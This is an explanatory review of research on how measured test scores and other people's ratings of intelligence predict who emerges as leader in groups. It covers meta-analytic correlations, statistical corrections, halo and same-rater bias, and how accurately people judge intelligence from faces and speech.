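# Measured and perceived intelligence as predictors of who becomes leader

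## What is being compared, and what does a correlation of .2 or .6 mean?

Psychologists have asked for about a century whether intelligent people are more likely to become leaders, and the answer depends on how they measure intelligence. Scores on an intelligence test correlate at about .2 with becoming the leader of a group, while other people's ratings of a person's intelligence correlate at about .6. Both figures come from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies. The gap between them is puzzling because tests and ratings both attempt to measure the same quality.

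### The four quantities

Measured intelligence is a person's score on a standardized test of reasoning, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Older papers call it "paper-and-pencil" intelligence. A common example is the Wonderlic, in which people have twelve minutes to answer fifty short questions on words, numbers and logic. Employers also give this test to job applicants.

Perceived intelligence is how intelligent other people rate a person to be. A researcher might let a small group work together and then ask each member to rate the others' intelligence from 1 to 7. The average of the ratings a person receives is their perceived intelligence. It may reflect real ability, but it may equally reflect fluency, confidence, looks or an existing reputation.

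Leader emergence means that others choose, nominate or rate a person as leader, usually in a group with no appointed leader. The classic setting is the leaderless group discussion, in which a researcher gives a handful of people a problem to discuss without a chair, then asks each of them who led and counts the nominations. Outside the laboratory, the term is used more broadly. Badura, Galvin and Lee (2022), in *Leadership Emergence*, reviewed 270 studies of how people become informal or formal leaders. Researchers have not measured emergence consistently, and *Revisiting emergence in emergent leadership*, a critical review of the field, also criticizes tautological definitions. If a study defines an emergent leader as someone whom others see as having a leader's qualities, and intelligence is among those qualities, then perceived intelligence and leader emergence overlap by definition.

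Leader effectiveness is how well someone who already leads performs, judged by ratings or by the group's results. One way to measure results is a survival exercise. The group imagines a plane crash or shipwreck, agrees on a ranking of salvaged items by usefulness, and is scored on how close its ranking comes to that of survival experts. The score does not depend on anyone's impression of the leader, but a good ranking may be due more to a knowledgeable member than to the leader.

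Emergence (who gets to lead) and effectiveness (how well they lead) need separate names because the people who become leaders are not always those who would lead well. *A theoretical integration of leader emergence and leadership effectiveness* (2024) uses the terms "over-emergence" and "under-emergence" for, roughly, people who lead more than their effectiveness warrants and people who would lead well but do not get the chance. The correlations of .2 and .6 concern only emergence, so neither measures how much intelligence helps a leader do the job.

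### What the numbers mean

A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Zero means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. To calculate it, a researcher first converts each score into the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) it lies above or below the average. On most IQ scales the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 115 becomes +1 and a score of 85 becomes −1. The researcher then multiplies each person's two converted scores together, and the average of these products is the correlation.

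Suppose two people score +1 on an intelligence test and two score −1. On leadership, the two high scorers get +1.4 and −0.2, and the two low scorers get +0.2 and −1.4. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 1.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.4. These add up to 2.4, and dividing by four gives a correlation of .6. Even at .6, one of the high scorers ranks below one of the low scorers as a leader. If the leadership scores were instead +1.18, −0.78, +0.78 and −1.18, the correlation would drop to .2, and the gap between those two people would grow from 0.4 to 1.56.

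Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, point out that an average of cross-products is not something anyone can see or feel. They repeat the rule of thumb of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called .1 small, .3 medium and .5 large, but those labels are hardly more concrete. A better translation comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two people at random. How likely is it that the one who scores higher on the first quantity also scores higher on the second? If the two quantities jointly follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, the probability is

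1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

The formula can be derived geometrically. When two people are compared, the differences between their scores on the test and on leadership (the first person's minus the second's) have the same correlation *r* as the scores themselves. In standard units, the leadership difference is therefore *r* times the test difference, plus √(1 − *r*²) times a random amount unrelated to the test. If the test difference is plotted on one axis of a plane and the random amount on the other, every direction from the center is equally likely. The first person has the higher test score in half the plane, or 180 degrees. Within that half, the first person also leads more across 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is *r*. For *r* = .60 that angle is 36.9 degrees, and 126.9 out of 180 is about 70%. For *r* = .19, a more exact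 value for the test scores, the angle is about 11 degrees, and 101 out of 180 is about 56%.

Of two random people, the one who scores higher on an intelligence test is the more leader-like 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The one others rate as more intelligent is the more leader-like 70% of the time. For comparison, fathers' and sons' heights correlated at .40 in data that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time (Wuensch, 2015, in the teaching note *CL*). Test scores predict leadership less well than a father's height predicts his son's, while ratings of intelligence predict leadership better. As an example of a strong relationship, Liu and colleagues cite the correlation of .77 between scores on two American tests, the ACT for college admission and the ASVAB for military recruits.

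| Quantities compared | Correlation | Chance that the higher of two people on one is also higher on the other | Share of variance in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured intelligence and leader emergence | .19 | 56% | 4% |
| Fathers' height and sons' height | .40 | 63% | 16% |
| Perceived intelligence and leader emergence | .60 | 70% | 36% |
| College admission test and military entrance test | .77 | 78% | 59% |

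The last column is the square of the correlation, which researchers call the variance explained. On this measure the ratio is nine to one, 36% against 4%. Measured as improvement on a coin toss, the ratio is about three to one, roughly 20 percentage points against 6. Both measures are correct, but the second is closer to what most people want to know.

The figures of 56% and 70% are approximations, because leadership nominations seldom follow a bell curve. In many groups, one person gets most of the nominations and several people get none. A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. The same .6 could result if a reputation for intelligence made people leaders, if leading gave people that reputation, or if something else, such as talking a great deal, produced both.

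### What can push the figures up or down

Part of the gap may come from how the variables are measured. One reason correlations tend to be too low is unreliable measurement. Results from a short test or a handful of nominations depend a good deal on chance, which weakens their correlation with anything else. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .80, an observed correlation of .24 becomes .30 after correction.

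The other is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the people in a study differ less from one another than people in the population do. University students are the usual example, because admission has already removed most of the low scorers. If test scores and leadership correlate at .30 in the whole population, the correlation will be about .19 in a sample whose test scores spread only 60% as widely. Some corrected correlations adjust for this too. But range restriction can hardly account for the whole gap. To shrink a correlation of .60 to .19, the sample's scores would need a standard deviation of about 4 IQ points instead of the population's 15, and university students' scores vary more than that.

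Other problems tend to make the correlation for ratings too high. One is the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of one of a person's qualities to raise ratings of their others. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook of personnel selection, reports a case from the psychologist Edward Thorndike in which one judge rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at .58 with ratings of leadership, which is almost exactly the modern figure, but also at .64 with ratings of character and .51 with ratings of physique. Intelligence and physique are probably not so closely related in reality. A general liking for some cadets over others would explain the correlation between their ratings, and could also explain much of the .58. This was a single judge, though, and perhaps an unusually undiscriminating one.

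In a more recent experiment, reported in *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 people. They had 2,748 raters judge the original and filtered versions, with no rater seeing the same person twice. The filter changed only how people looked, but it raised ratings of their intelligence as well as their attractiveness. Among the original faces, attractiveness ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in intelligence ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about .57. Among the filtered faces, they accounted for 4%, and the researchers suggest that extra beauty makes little difference to how intelligent a face looks once it is already attractive. The raters had almost nothing but appearance to go on, so the effect may well be weaker among people who have spent half an hour solving a problem together.

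Same-rater bias is the inflation of a correlation when the same people supply both ratings. One cause is halo. Another is implicit theories, the beliefs raters already hold about which qualities go together. A group member who thinks that leaders are clever, and who has just named Maria as leader, has a reason to rate her as clever regardless of what she said. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, estimated the size of the problem from 233 correlations in 59 published meta-analyses. For pairs of favorable qualities, correlations from a single source averaged 1.65 times those from separate sources.

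Dividing .60 by that ratio gives about .36, which is still nearly twice the figure for test scores. This would be the correlation without the inflation if every study behind the .60 had used the same people for both ratings and the inflation were average. The estimate is rough because the ratio varied widely. The middle of the range that Podsakoff and colleagues report runs from 1.09 to 2.18, which would give a correlation between .55 and .28. Their data also cover a wide range of workplace attitudes and behavior, not intelligence and leadership specifically. Using a second set of raters doesn't remove every halo effect either. If everyone in a group is impressed by the same person's good looks, one half's ratings of intelligence will still agree with the other half's ratings of leadership.

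Mediation is a causal pattern, not an error, in which one variable affects another through a third. For example, ability may give a person a reputation for ability, and that reputation may help them become leader. Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, proposed this pattern and tested it on 347 business students in an assessment center, a series of exercises in which observers judge people's skills. Their model fitted the data well, and they concluded that perceived intellectual competence might be an important route to leadership in small groups. They were right to say "might", because models that put the variables in a different causal order can often fit the same correlations.

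Mediation makes a testable prediction. If ability affected leadership only through reputation, the correlation between test scores and leadership would equal the correlation between test scores and perceived intelligence multiplied by the correlation between perceived intelligence and leadership. Test scores correlate .19 with leadership and perceived intelligence correlates .60 with it, so test scores would have to correlate about .32 with perceived intelligence, or about .53 if the discounted .36 is used in place of .60. Testing mediation therefore requires knowing how accurately people judge one another's intelligence.

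### Three readings of the gap

One reading, which takes the two figures at face value, is that people gain influence by appearing intelligent, whether or not they are. Group members respond to signs of intelligence, such as quick answers and an assured manner, and real ability helps only to the extent that it produces those signs. If this is right, making someone look more able should increase their influence even when their ability stays the same.

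It is also possible that group members want the most capable person to lead but cannot tell who that is, because half an hour of talk is weak evidence of how well someone reasons. That would explain the low correlation between test scores and leadership. If so, measured intelligence should predict leadership much better when members have a reliable way to check who is right.

The high figure may largely reflect how people make the ratings. Someone who has just picked a leader may go on to describe that leader in flattering terms, including "intelligent". Perceived intelligence would then be more a result of the choice than a cause of it. In that case, the correlation should fall toward the figure for test scores when different people rate leadership and intelligence, or when raters judge intelligence before anyone has had a chance to lead.

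## How strongly do measured and perceived intelligence predict who becomes leader?

Both figures, .2 and .6, come from a single meta-analysis. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) collected 151 independent samples from 96 sources, with 40,652 people in all. They recorded whether each study examined who becomes leader or how well leaders perform, and whether it tested people's intelligence or asked others to judge it, as in the assessment-center study by Rubin and colleagues. They also recorded whether each study measured leadership by results or by people's impressions, and they coded the leader's stress and directiveness, which matter more for performance than for who becomes leader.

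The average correlation between intelligence and leadership across all 151 samples was .17. By the formula in the previous section, the more intelligent of two random people would be the more leader-like about 55% of the time. Judge and colleagues then corrected the correlation upward, first to .21 and then to .27. Later writers quote all three correlations, often without saying which one they mean.

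### From .17 to .27

The first correction is for unreliable measurement. The reliabilities of the intelligence and leadership measures averaged .88 and .77, so the corrected correlation is

.17 / √(.88 × .77) = .17 / .82 ≈ .21

This is an estimate of the correlation that researchers would have found with perfectly reliable measures of both qualities, in the same people.

The second correction is for range restriction, and it changes the people. Judge and colleagues compared the spread of test scores in the studies with the spread in the norm groups that test publishers describe in their manuals. The ratio of the two standard deviations, usually written *u*, averaged .835. On an IQ scale, that is a standard deviation of about 12.5 points where the population has 15. The standard formula for the corrected correlation is

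(*r*/*u*) / √(1 + *r*²(1/*u*² − 1))

With *r* = .21 and *u* = .835, the top of the fraction is about .251 and the bottom about 1.01, so the result is .25.

The published figure is .27 because Judge and colleagues corrected each study separately and then averaged the results. If one study's sample varied as much as the population (*u* = 1) and another had *u* = .67, their average *u* would be .835, which calls for multiplying the correlation by about 1.20. But the two studies' own multipliers are 1 and 1.49, which average 1.25. The multiplier rises more than proportionately as samples narrow, so averaging separate corrections tends to give a higher figure than correcting once at the average *u*.

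In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite data from 174 colleges and universities on the SAT, the American college admission test. Applicants' scores at each school spread 1.2 times as widely as those of the students who enrolled, which makes *u* about .83, close to Judge and colleagues' .835. Applicants to a particular college already differ less from one another than people in the general population do, so for student samples Judge and colleagues' correction looks moderate, if anything.

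Whether to make the correction depends on the question. The .27 applies to groups drawn at random from the whole population, and few real groups are like that. Students work with other students and engineers with other engineers. Even the applicants for one job vary about 10% less in ability than the workforce as a whole, according to figures that Sackett and colleagues cite from earlier research. The .21 is therefore more relevant to predicting who will take charge in a committee or project team. The .27 is closer to the answer for juries or conscripts.

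### The figures for emergence

The averages so far combine emergence with effectiveness and tests with ratings. Judge and colleagues also reported emergence separately, and those results show the gap between tests and ratings. The last column below is calculated from the previous two.

| How the studies measured intelligence | Number of correlations | Correlation with leader emergence, corrected for unreliability | Also corrected for range restriction | Standard deviation of the true correlations | Middle 80% of true correlations |
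|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other people | 9 | .60 | .65 | .28 | .29 to 1.0 |
| Tests | 65 | .19 | .25 | .12 | .10 to .40 |

The gap between ratings and tests exists with or without the two corrections. If the average reliabilities of .88 and .77 also hold for these studies, the raw correlations were about .49 for ratings and .16 for tests, so the first was still about three times as large. The range correction raises the correlation for tests by almost a third and the one for ratings by less than a tenth, but the difference between them stays at about .40.

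It is also unclear what range restriction means for ratings. No manual gives the population spread of reputations, as a test manual can for test scores, and a group member who rates five colleagues from 1 to 7 is probably comparing them with one another. For perceived intelligence, .60 is therefore a safer figure than .65.

The standard deviations in the table are estimates of how much the true correlation varies between settings. Correlations also vary from study to study by chance. In a sample of about 270 people, the average size in this meta-analysis, a true correlation of .17 will typically come out about .06 too high or too low. Meta-analysts estimate how much variation chance and other artifacts would produce, subtract it, and treat the rest as real. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the middle 80% lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. For tests, that range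 is .25 ± 1.28 × .12, or roughly .10 to .40. For ratings, it is .65 ± 1.28 × .28, or .29 to 1.01, which is capped at 1.0 because no correlation can be higher.

If two people were picked at random, the one with the higher test score would be the more leader-like between 53% and 63% of the time, depending on the setting. The one with the better reputation for intelligence would be the more leader-like between 59% and 100% of the time. The ranges overlap a little, from 59% to 63% (correlations of .29 to .40), so test scores in some settings probably predict leadership as well as reputation does in others.

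A range that reaches a perfect correlation suggests a problem with the data. With an average of .65 and a standard deviation of .28, a bell curve would put about a tenth of the true correlations above 1, which is impossible. Either the true values don't follow a bell curve, the corrections have pushed some estimates too high, or nine studies are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and possibly all three.

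### What nine studies can bear

The average for ratings is much less certain than the average for tests. If the nine rating correlations are a random draw from settings that differ as much as the table indicates, the standard error of their average is at least .28/√9, or about .09. With so few values, the 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors, so the range is .43 to .87. The same calculation for the 65 test correlations gives a standard error of .015 and a range of .22 to .28.

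These margins are, if anything, too narrow, because they leave out the sampling error within each study and give all nine studies equal weight. Meta-analysts usually give large samples more weight, so one or two big studies can dominate an average of nine.

Even so, the two ranges are well separated. Nine varied studies are enough to show that ratings of intelligence correlate more strongly with leadership than test scores do, at least as researchers have measured them, but too few to establish the size of the difference precisely. The data are compatible with a true average correlation of either .45 or .85.

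The comparison has another weakness, which more studies of the same kind would not fix. The studies that used ratings of intelligence may differ in other ways from those that used test scores. If researchers tended to collect ratings in small groups that had just worked together, and test scores in larger and more formal settings, some of the gap would be due to the settings. A better design would measure the same people's intelligence both ways and correlate each measure with the same leadership votes.

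Same-rater bias could narrow the gap further. Dividing the bottom of the range, .43, by Podsakoff and colleagues' average factor of 1.65 gives .26, almost the same as the figure for tests. This is a pessimistic case, not a best guess, because it assumes that the nine studies overstated the correlation by chance and that all of them used the same raters for both qualities. But these two problems together would be enough to remove most of the gap.

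### Why an earlier meta-analysis found .50

Before 2004 the usual figure was much higher. Lord, De Vader and Alliger (1986), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relation Between Personality Traits and Leadership Perceptions*, put the corrected correlation between intelligence and leadership at .50. Reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 had found no trait that consistently set leaders apart from other people, and most leadership researchers had stopped taking traits seriously. Lord and colleagues argued that later writers had misread those reviews, treating conclusions about who emerges as leader as if they were about who leads well. They pooled the results and found that intelligence, dominance and masculinity were each related to whether people see someone as a leader.

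Their .50 is based on 18 correlations, while the later meta-analysis had 65 for tests alone. For almost a quarter of the people in their data, intelligence was rated by someone else rather than measured by a test. Their figure therefore combines the two rows of the table, measured and perceived intelligence, which the later meta-analysis separates.

That mixture explains some, but not most, of the difference between .50 and .19. If the correlation is .60 for a quarter of the people and .19 for the rest, the average is about .29. For the average to reach .50, the correlation for the other three quarters would have to be about .47, far above anything Judge and colleagues found for tests.

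School grades may account for part of what is left, since some studies used them as a measure of intelligence. Grades depend partly on reasoning, but also on diligence and getting along with teachers, both of which could help a person become leader. Classmates also tend to know who gets good grades, so grades can affect a person's reputation in a way that a private intelligence test doesn't. But with only 18 correlations, chance could also have moved the average a good deal, so what is left can't be divided among these explanations with any confidence.

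The two meta-analyses also disagree about how much the link between intelligence and leadership varies. Lord and colleagues concluded that differences in method explained most of the disagreement between studies, which would mean that intelligence matters about equally in all kinds of groups. Judge and colleagues had far more data and still found substantial variation after removing the artifacts, even among studies that used tests. The later meta-analysis is more reliable on both points.

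### Later estimates

Researchers have published several large meta-analyses of leadership since 2004, but hardly any revisit this question. *Who emerges as a leader?* (Ensari, Riggio and colleagues, 2011) covers the most relevant setting, combining 196 results from 45 studies of leaderless group discussions. It singles out extraversion and an authoritarian personality as predictors, not intelligence.

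Two other meta-analyses that covered intelligence, *Great man or great myth?* (Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues, 2011) and *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011), examined it as a predictor of how well leaders perform. More recent work on who becomes leader has turned to other traits. *Personality and leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) covers personality, using 120 samples and 32,579 people, and *The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025) is a meta-analysis of physical attractiveness.

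Amari's (2023) master's thesis, *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, is a second-order meta-analysis, which collects the results of earlier meta-analyses. Its correlation of .19 between general mental ability and leader emergence is not a new estimate, but Judge and colleagues' figure from the same 65 correlations. The 95% confidence interval printed beside it, .24 to .30, does not contain .19 because it belongs to Judge and colleagues' overall average of .27.

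Other writers have made more serious errors in reporting the numbers. DeRue and colleagues give .21 as the correlation between intelligence and leader effectiveness, although it is the average for emergence and effectiveness together. Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Leadership Status Through Trait Emotional Intelligence and Cognitive Ability*, report that cognitive ability correlates at .65 with leader emergence, but that is the figure for perceived intelligence, and the figure for tested ability is .25. A reader who relied on their sentence would overestimate how well tested intelligence predicts who becomes leader and would miss the gap between measured and perceived intelligence.

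The new data in the same paper suggest nearly the reverse. Zadorozhny and colleagues analyzed 6,247 employees in the United Kingdom, about two thirds of them managers, who had taken a five-part ability test and completed a long personality questionnaire on emotional intelligence. With age, gender, education, working hours and the questionnaire scores held constant, none of the five ability scores predicted who was a manager. Sociability did predict it, with each additional point on its seven-point scale multiplying the odds of being a manager by 2.7.

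This is weaker evidence against ability than it may seem. In an earlier study that used the same ability test but controlled only for age and gender, all five scores predicted management level. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that emotional intelligence absorbs the effect of ability. Education is at least as plausible an explanation, as they partly acknowledge. If able people get more schooling and employers promote people with degrees, controlling for education removes one of the main ways ability could lead to a management job. Employers also appoint managers, often for their experience and credentials, whereas members of a leaderless group choose a leader based on what they have just seen.

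The best available estimate for measured intelligence is still .19, based on 65 correlations. Apparently nobody has re-estimated the .60 for perceived intelligence since 2004, though a thesis or the tables of a broader review could contain a newer figure. The larger estimate therefore still depends on nine correlations that are more than twenty years old. A new meta-analysis that separated studies with one set of raters from studies with two would probably do more to settle the matter than any single experiment.

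### Is .27 surprisingly low?

Judge and colleagues concluded that the link between intelligence and leadership was considerably weaker than people had believed. One of their benchmarks was the correlation between intelligence and job performance, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) had estimated at .51. If that estimate is right, it is odd that intelligence tests predict leadership only about half as strongly.

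The .51, however, began as an observed correlation of .28 in studies that the US Employment Service ran on jobs of medium complexity. Hunter corrected it to .36 for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, then to .51 for range restriction, estimating that workers' test scores spread only .67 as widely as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues reject the range correction because the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone, and hiring on some other basis narrows the spread of test scores only slightly. If an employer takes the top 30% of applicants on an interview that correlates .5 with the test, their test scores still spread about .90 as widely as those of all applicants. In 264 later studies of the same test, workers' scores spread .94 as widely as applicants' scores. Without the range correction, and with European and British data added, Sackett and colleagues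 estimate the correlation at .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then pooled studies from this century only and arrived at .22. Other specialists disagree strongly. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defend range corrections for studies of existing employees and deny that the true figure is much lower than people had thought. Sackett's group replied in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that a correction factor taken from studies of applicants cannot simply be applied to existing employees. The dispute continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues reaffirmed the case for using such tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. Sackett and colleagues have the better argument about the .51, because hiring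 would have had to follow the test almost perfectly to narrow the scores that much. It is less clear whether the right figure is .22, .31 or something higher.

The .31 correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance is corrected for unreliable job ratings, but not for the unreliability of the test or for range restriction. Correcting Judge and colleagues' .17 correlation between intelligence and leadership in the same way gives a little under .20, which is lower than .31 but close to the .22 for recent studies.

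Before any corrections, the average correlation between test scores and job performance is .16 in the recent meta-analysis, against .17 for leadership. The two meta-analyses are almost the same size, and the one on job performance covers 153 samples and 40,740 people. So test scores seem to predict leadership about as well as they predict performance in today's jobs. The corrected correlation of .27 for leadership is low by comparison only if the defenders of the .51 for job performance are right.

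In the results that Amari collected, extraversion and conscientiousness each correlate at .33 with leader emergence and openness to experience at .24, all somewhat above the .19 for intelligence tests. Being outgoing or dependable seems to help a person become leader more than being clever does, but none of these correlations is high, which is normal for research on differences between people. Amari describes a survey by Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2016) of more than 700 correlations from meta-analyses in this field. Fewer than 3% reached .50, so Gignac and Szodorai proposed calling .10 small, .20 moderate and .30 large.

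By that standard, the correlation for tests is ordinary, but the .60 for perceived intelligence is unusually high. Even its raw equivalent, about .49, would rank near the top 3% of correlations psychologists have reported in this field.

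## How well can people judge who is intelligent?

If ability helps people become leaders only by giving them a reputation for ability, test scores should correlate at about .32 with perceived intelligence, or at about .53 if same-rater bias has inflated the .60. Psychologists have been estimating this correlation since at least 1921. They ask judges to rate someone's intelligence from a photograph or film, or ask an acquaintance to rate it, and compare the ratings with the person's score on an intelligence test. Most of the correlations are near .3.

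### Strangers, acquaintances and partners

*Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women* (Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr, 2014) cites earlier correlations between judged and measured intelligence of .28 for strangers who see a photograph, .38 for strangers who see a film with sound, and .31 for intimate acquaintances. People are no better at judging their own intelligence. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which self-estimates correlated at .33 with test scores.

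| Who judges, and from what | Correlation with test score | Chance that the better-rated of two people has the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, from a photograph | .28 | 59% |
| Strangers, from a film with sound | .38 | 62% |
| Intimate acquaintances | .31 | 60% |
| The person themselves | .33 | 61% |

The figures for films and acquaintances appear to come from a single experiment. Borkenau and Liebler (1993), in *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence with Self-Ratings, Partner Ratings*, gave people an intelligence test, filmed them, and collected ratings from acquaintances and from strangers who watched the film. The strangers' ratings were related to the test scores only when the film had sound. Kleisner and colleagues give .31 for acquaintances and .29 for self-ratings, while Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković (2020), in *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental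 Intelligence*, give .29 and .32 respectively, probably from the same experiment. If so, at least one of the two papers contains a copying error, but it is too small to matter. The bigger limitation is that the estimate for acquaintances rests on one study, in which the acquaintances were people close to the person they rated, not colleagues or classmates.

People who have known someone for years judge that person's intelligence no better than strangers who have watched a short film. Part of the explanation may be statistical. Each stranger rates many people on the same scale, while each acquaintance rates only one, so a person's rating depends partly on how generous the acquaintance is. Researchers also usually average the ratings of several strangers, which cancels some of their errors. In addition, acquaintances may rarely see the person solve problems as hard as those on a test.

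One study suggests that people judge intelligence more accurately when they are close to the person. In *Love is not blind*, Hofer, Macher and Neubauer (2022) gave ability tests to 238 people who had been in a relationship for at least six months. Each participant, their partner, their closest friend and an acquaintance also estimated the participant's abilities. According to *Love isn't blind* (Manis, 2022), a press account of the study, partners were more accurate than friends or acquaintances in every domain, and about as accurate as the participants themselves.

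Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski found that people consistently think their romantic partners are much smarter than they really are, The Psychologist reports. These estimates can still correlate with the partners' test scores, because a correlation measures only whether judges put people in the right order. If everyone overestimated their partner by 20 IQ points, the correlation would not change.

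Members of a group choosing a leader have usually talked with one another, but not for long, so they know each other better than strangers do but less well than friends do. Hofer, Langmann and colleagues studied a similar level of acquaintance at a speed-dating event, where up to 14 strangers rated each participant's abilities after meeting them. They assessed each ability separately, so their results can't be summarized as one correlation for general intelligence. Friends had insight into participants' verbal intelligence that the participants themselves lacked, and strangers had such insight into their spatial intelligence. The second result is puzzling, because few people show their spatial ability on a date, and it could be a chance finding.

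The result for verbal intelligence has more support. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds and asked their peers to rate them. In the younger group, peers' ratings of verbal intelligence were valid, but self-ratings were not. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews several such studies, says verbal intelligence is often a "blind spot", meaning that other people judge it more accurately than the person does. In a discussion, people hear each other's vocabulary and reasoning, but they may learn little about how well a quiet member handles numbers or diagrams.

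### How judges get from a person to a rating

Researchers usually explain these judgments with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. Judges can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from cues they see and hear, such as posture or vocabulary. A cue's validity is its correlation with measured intelligence, and its utilization is its correlation with the judges' ratings. Judges are accurate to the extent that they rely on valid cues and ignore the others.

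In the simplest case, where the cues are unrelated to one another and the judges pick up no other valid information, accuracy is the sum, over all the cues, of validity times utilization:

accuracy = *v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂ + …

In a hypothetical example, judges respond to only two cues. Clear speech has a validity of .40 and a utilization of .50, while good looks have a validity of 0 and a utilization of .70. The judges' accuracy is .40 × .50 + 0 × .70, or .20. Swapping the two utilizations would raise their accuracy to .28.

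Looks, the useless cue, add nothing to the sum, but relying on them still makes judgments less accurate. Together the cues can't explain more than all of the variation in the ratings, so the squares of their utilizations can't add up to more than 1. This means that the more closely the ratings follow looks, the less closely they can follow other cues.

To apply the model, researchers record cues for each person and correlate each cue with the test scores and the ratings. Gifford and Reynolds (2001), in *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, did this with 13 cues that judges could see or hear. Judges may use a valid cue, use an invalid one, or neglect a valid one.

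### Attractiveness as a misleading cue

Attractiveness is the clearest example of a cue that people use to judge intelligence even though it says little or nothing about how intelligent someone is. Kleisner and colleagues photographed 40 male and 40 female biology students in Prague, with neutral expressions and no cosmetics or jewelry. The students also took a long intelligence test. Then 85 people rated the photographs for intelligence, and another 75 rated them for attractiveness.

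The two sets of ratings came from different people and correlated at .76. Looks influenced the ratings of intelligence, as they did when Gulati and colleagues applied a beauty filter to photographs. But attractiveness was not significantly related to test scores in either men or women.

The halo was much stronger for women (a correlation of .90) than for men (.50). In the lens model, if a cue correlates .90 with the ratings but not at all with measured intelligence, only 19% of the variation in the ratings is left for everything else. Even if all of that 19% reflected real intelligence, the ratings of women could correlate with their test scores at no more than √.19, or .44. For men, the maximum would be .87.

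The raters judged the men's intelligence more accurately than the women's. With age and attractiveness held constant, test scores accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation in the men's ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about .45. There was no relationship for the women. The finding for men is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. With only 40 faces, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .45 runs from about .15 to .67. The relationship also emerged only after the researchers statistically removed the influence of attractiveness, which people can't do when they look at a face.

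The .45 correlation also comes from averaging 85 people's ratings, which cancels many individual errors. When Kleisner and colleagues calculated the correlation for each rater separately, again controlling for attractiveness, it averaged .06 for the men's faces and .02 for the women's. They did not adjust for age in this calculation, so the two results are not exactly comparable. In a group of five, four people rate each member, and their average is likely to be closer in accuracy to one person's rating than to the average of 85.

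The raters also shared a stereotype about the shape of an intelligent face. They gave higher ratings to longer faces with a larger nose, a pointed chin and more distance between the eyes. None of these features was detectably related to the test scores. Something other than face shape helped the raters judge the men, and Kleisner and colleagues could only guess at what it was, suggesting gaze or skin texture among other possibilities.

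A study with more photographs found even weaker evidence that people can judge intelligence from faces. In *Blinded by Beauty*, Talamas, Mavor and Perrett (2016) had people rate photographs of 100 students at the University of St Andrews and compared the ratings with the students' grades. Perceived intelligence correlated at .81 with attractiveness but at only .07 with grades, and attractiveness correlated at .03 with grades. Grades depend on diligence as well as reasoning, so the .07 may understate how well the raters judged intelligence. But perceived conscientiousness correlated only somewhat more strongly with grades, at .18.

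### What people learn from speech

Speech is much more informative than looks, which is why Borkenau and Liebler's judges needed to hear people to judge their intelligence. Kleisner and colleagues cite a correlation of .53 between measured intelligence and rated fluency of speech. That would make fluency one of the most valid cues known, though .53 is the highest figure they cite, not an average.

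A recent German experiment examined which cues judges use and which judges use them well. Christoph Heine, Johannes Zimmermann, Daniel Leising and Michael Dufner published it in the journal *Intelligence* as "The good judge of intelligence". According to *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026), 198 people watched one-minute videos of 50 others whose intelligence the researchers had already tested. In the videos, people did tasks such as reading a weather report aloud, explaining what "symmetry" means, describing a recent pleasant experience or playing a short role. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy by how closely the ratings followed the test scores across the 50 people.

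The more accurate judges relied heavily on two valid cues: how clearly people articulated their words, and the vocabulary and content of what they said. The less accurate judges heard the same recordings but didn't fully use this information, which could cause as much error as misleading cues do. Weighing what someone says about symmetry takes more effort than noticing that they look good, and it requires the judge to understand symmetry.

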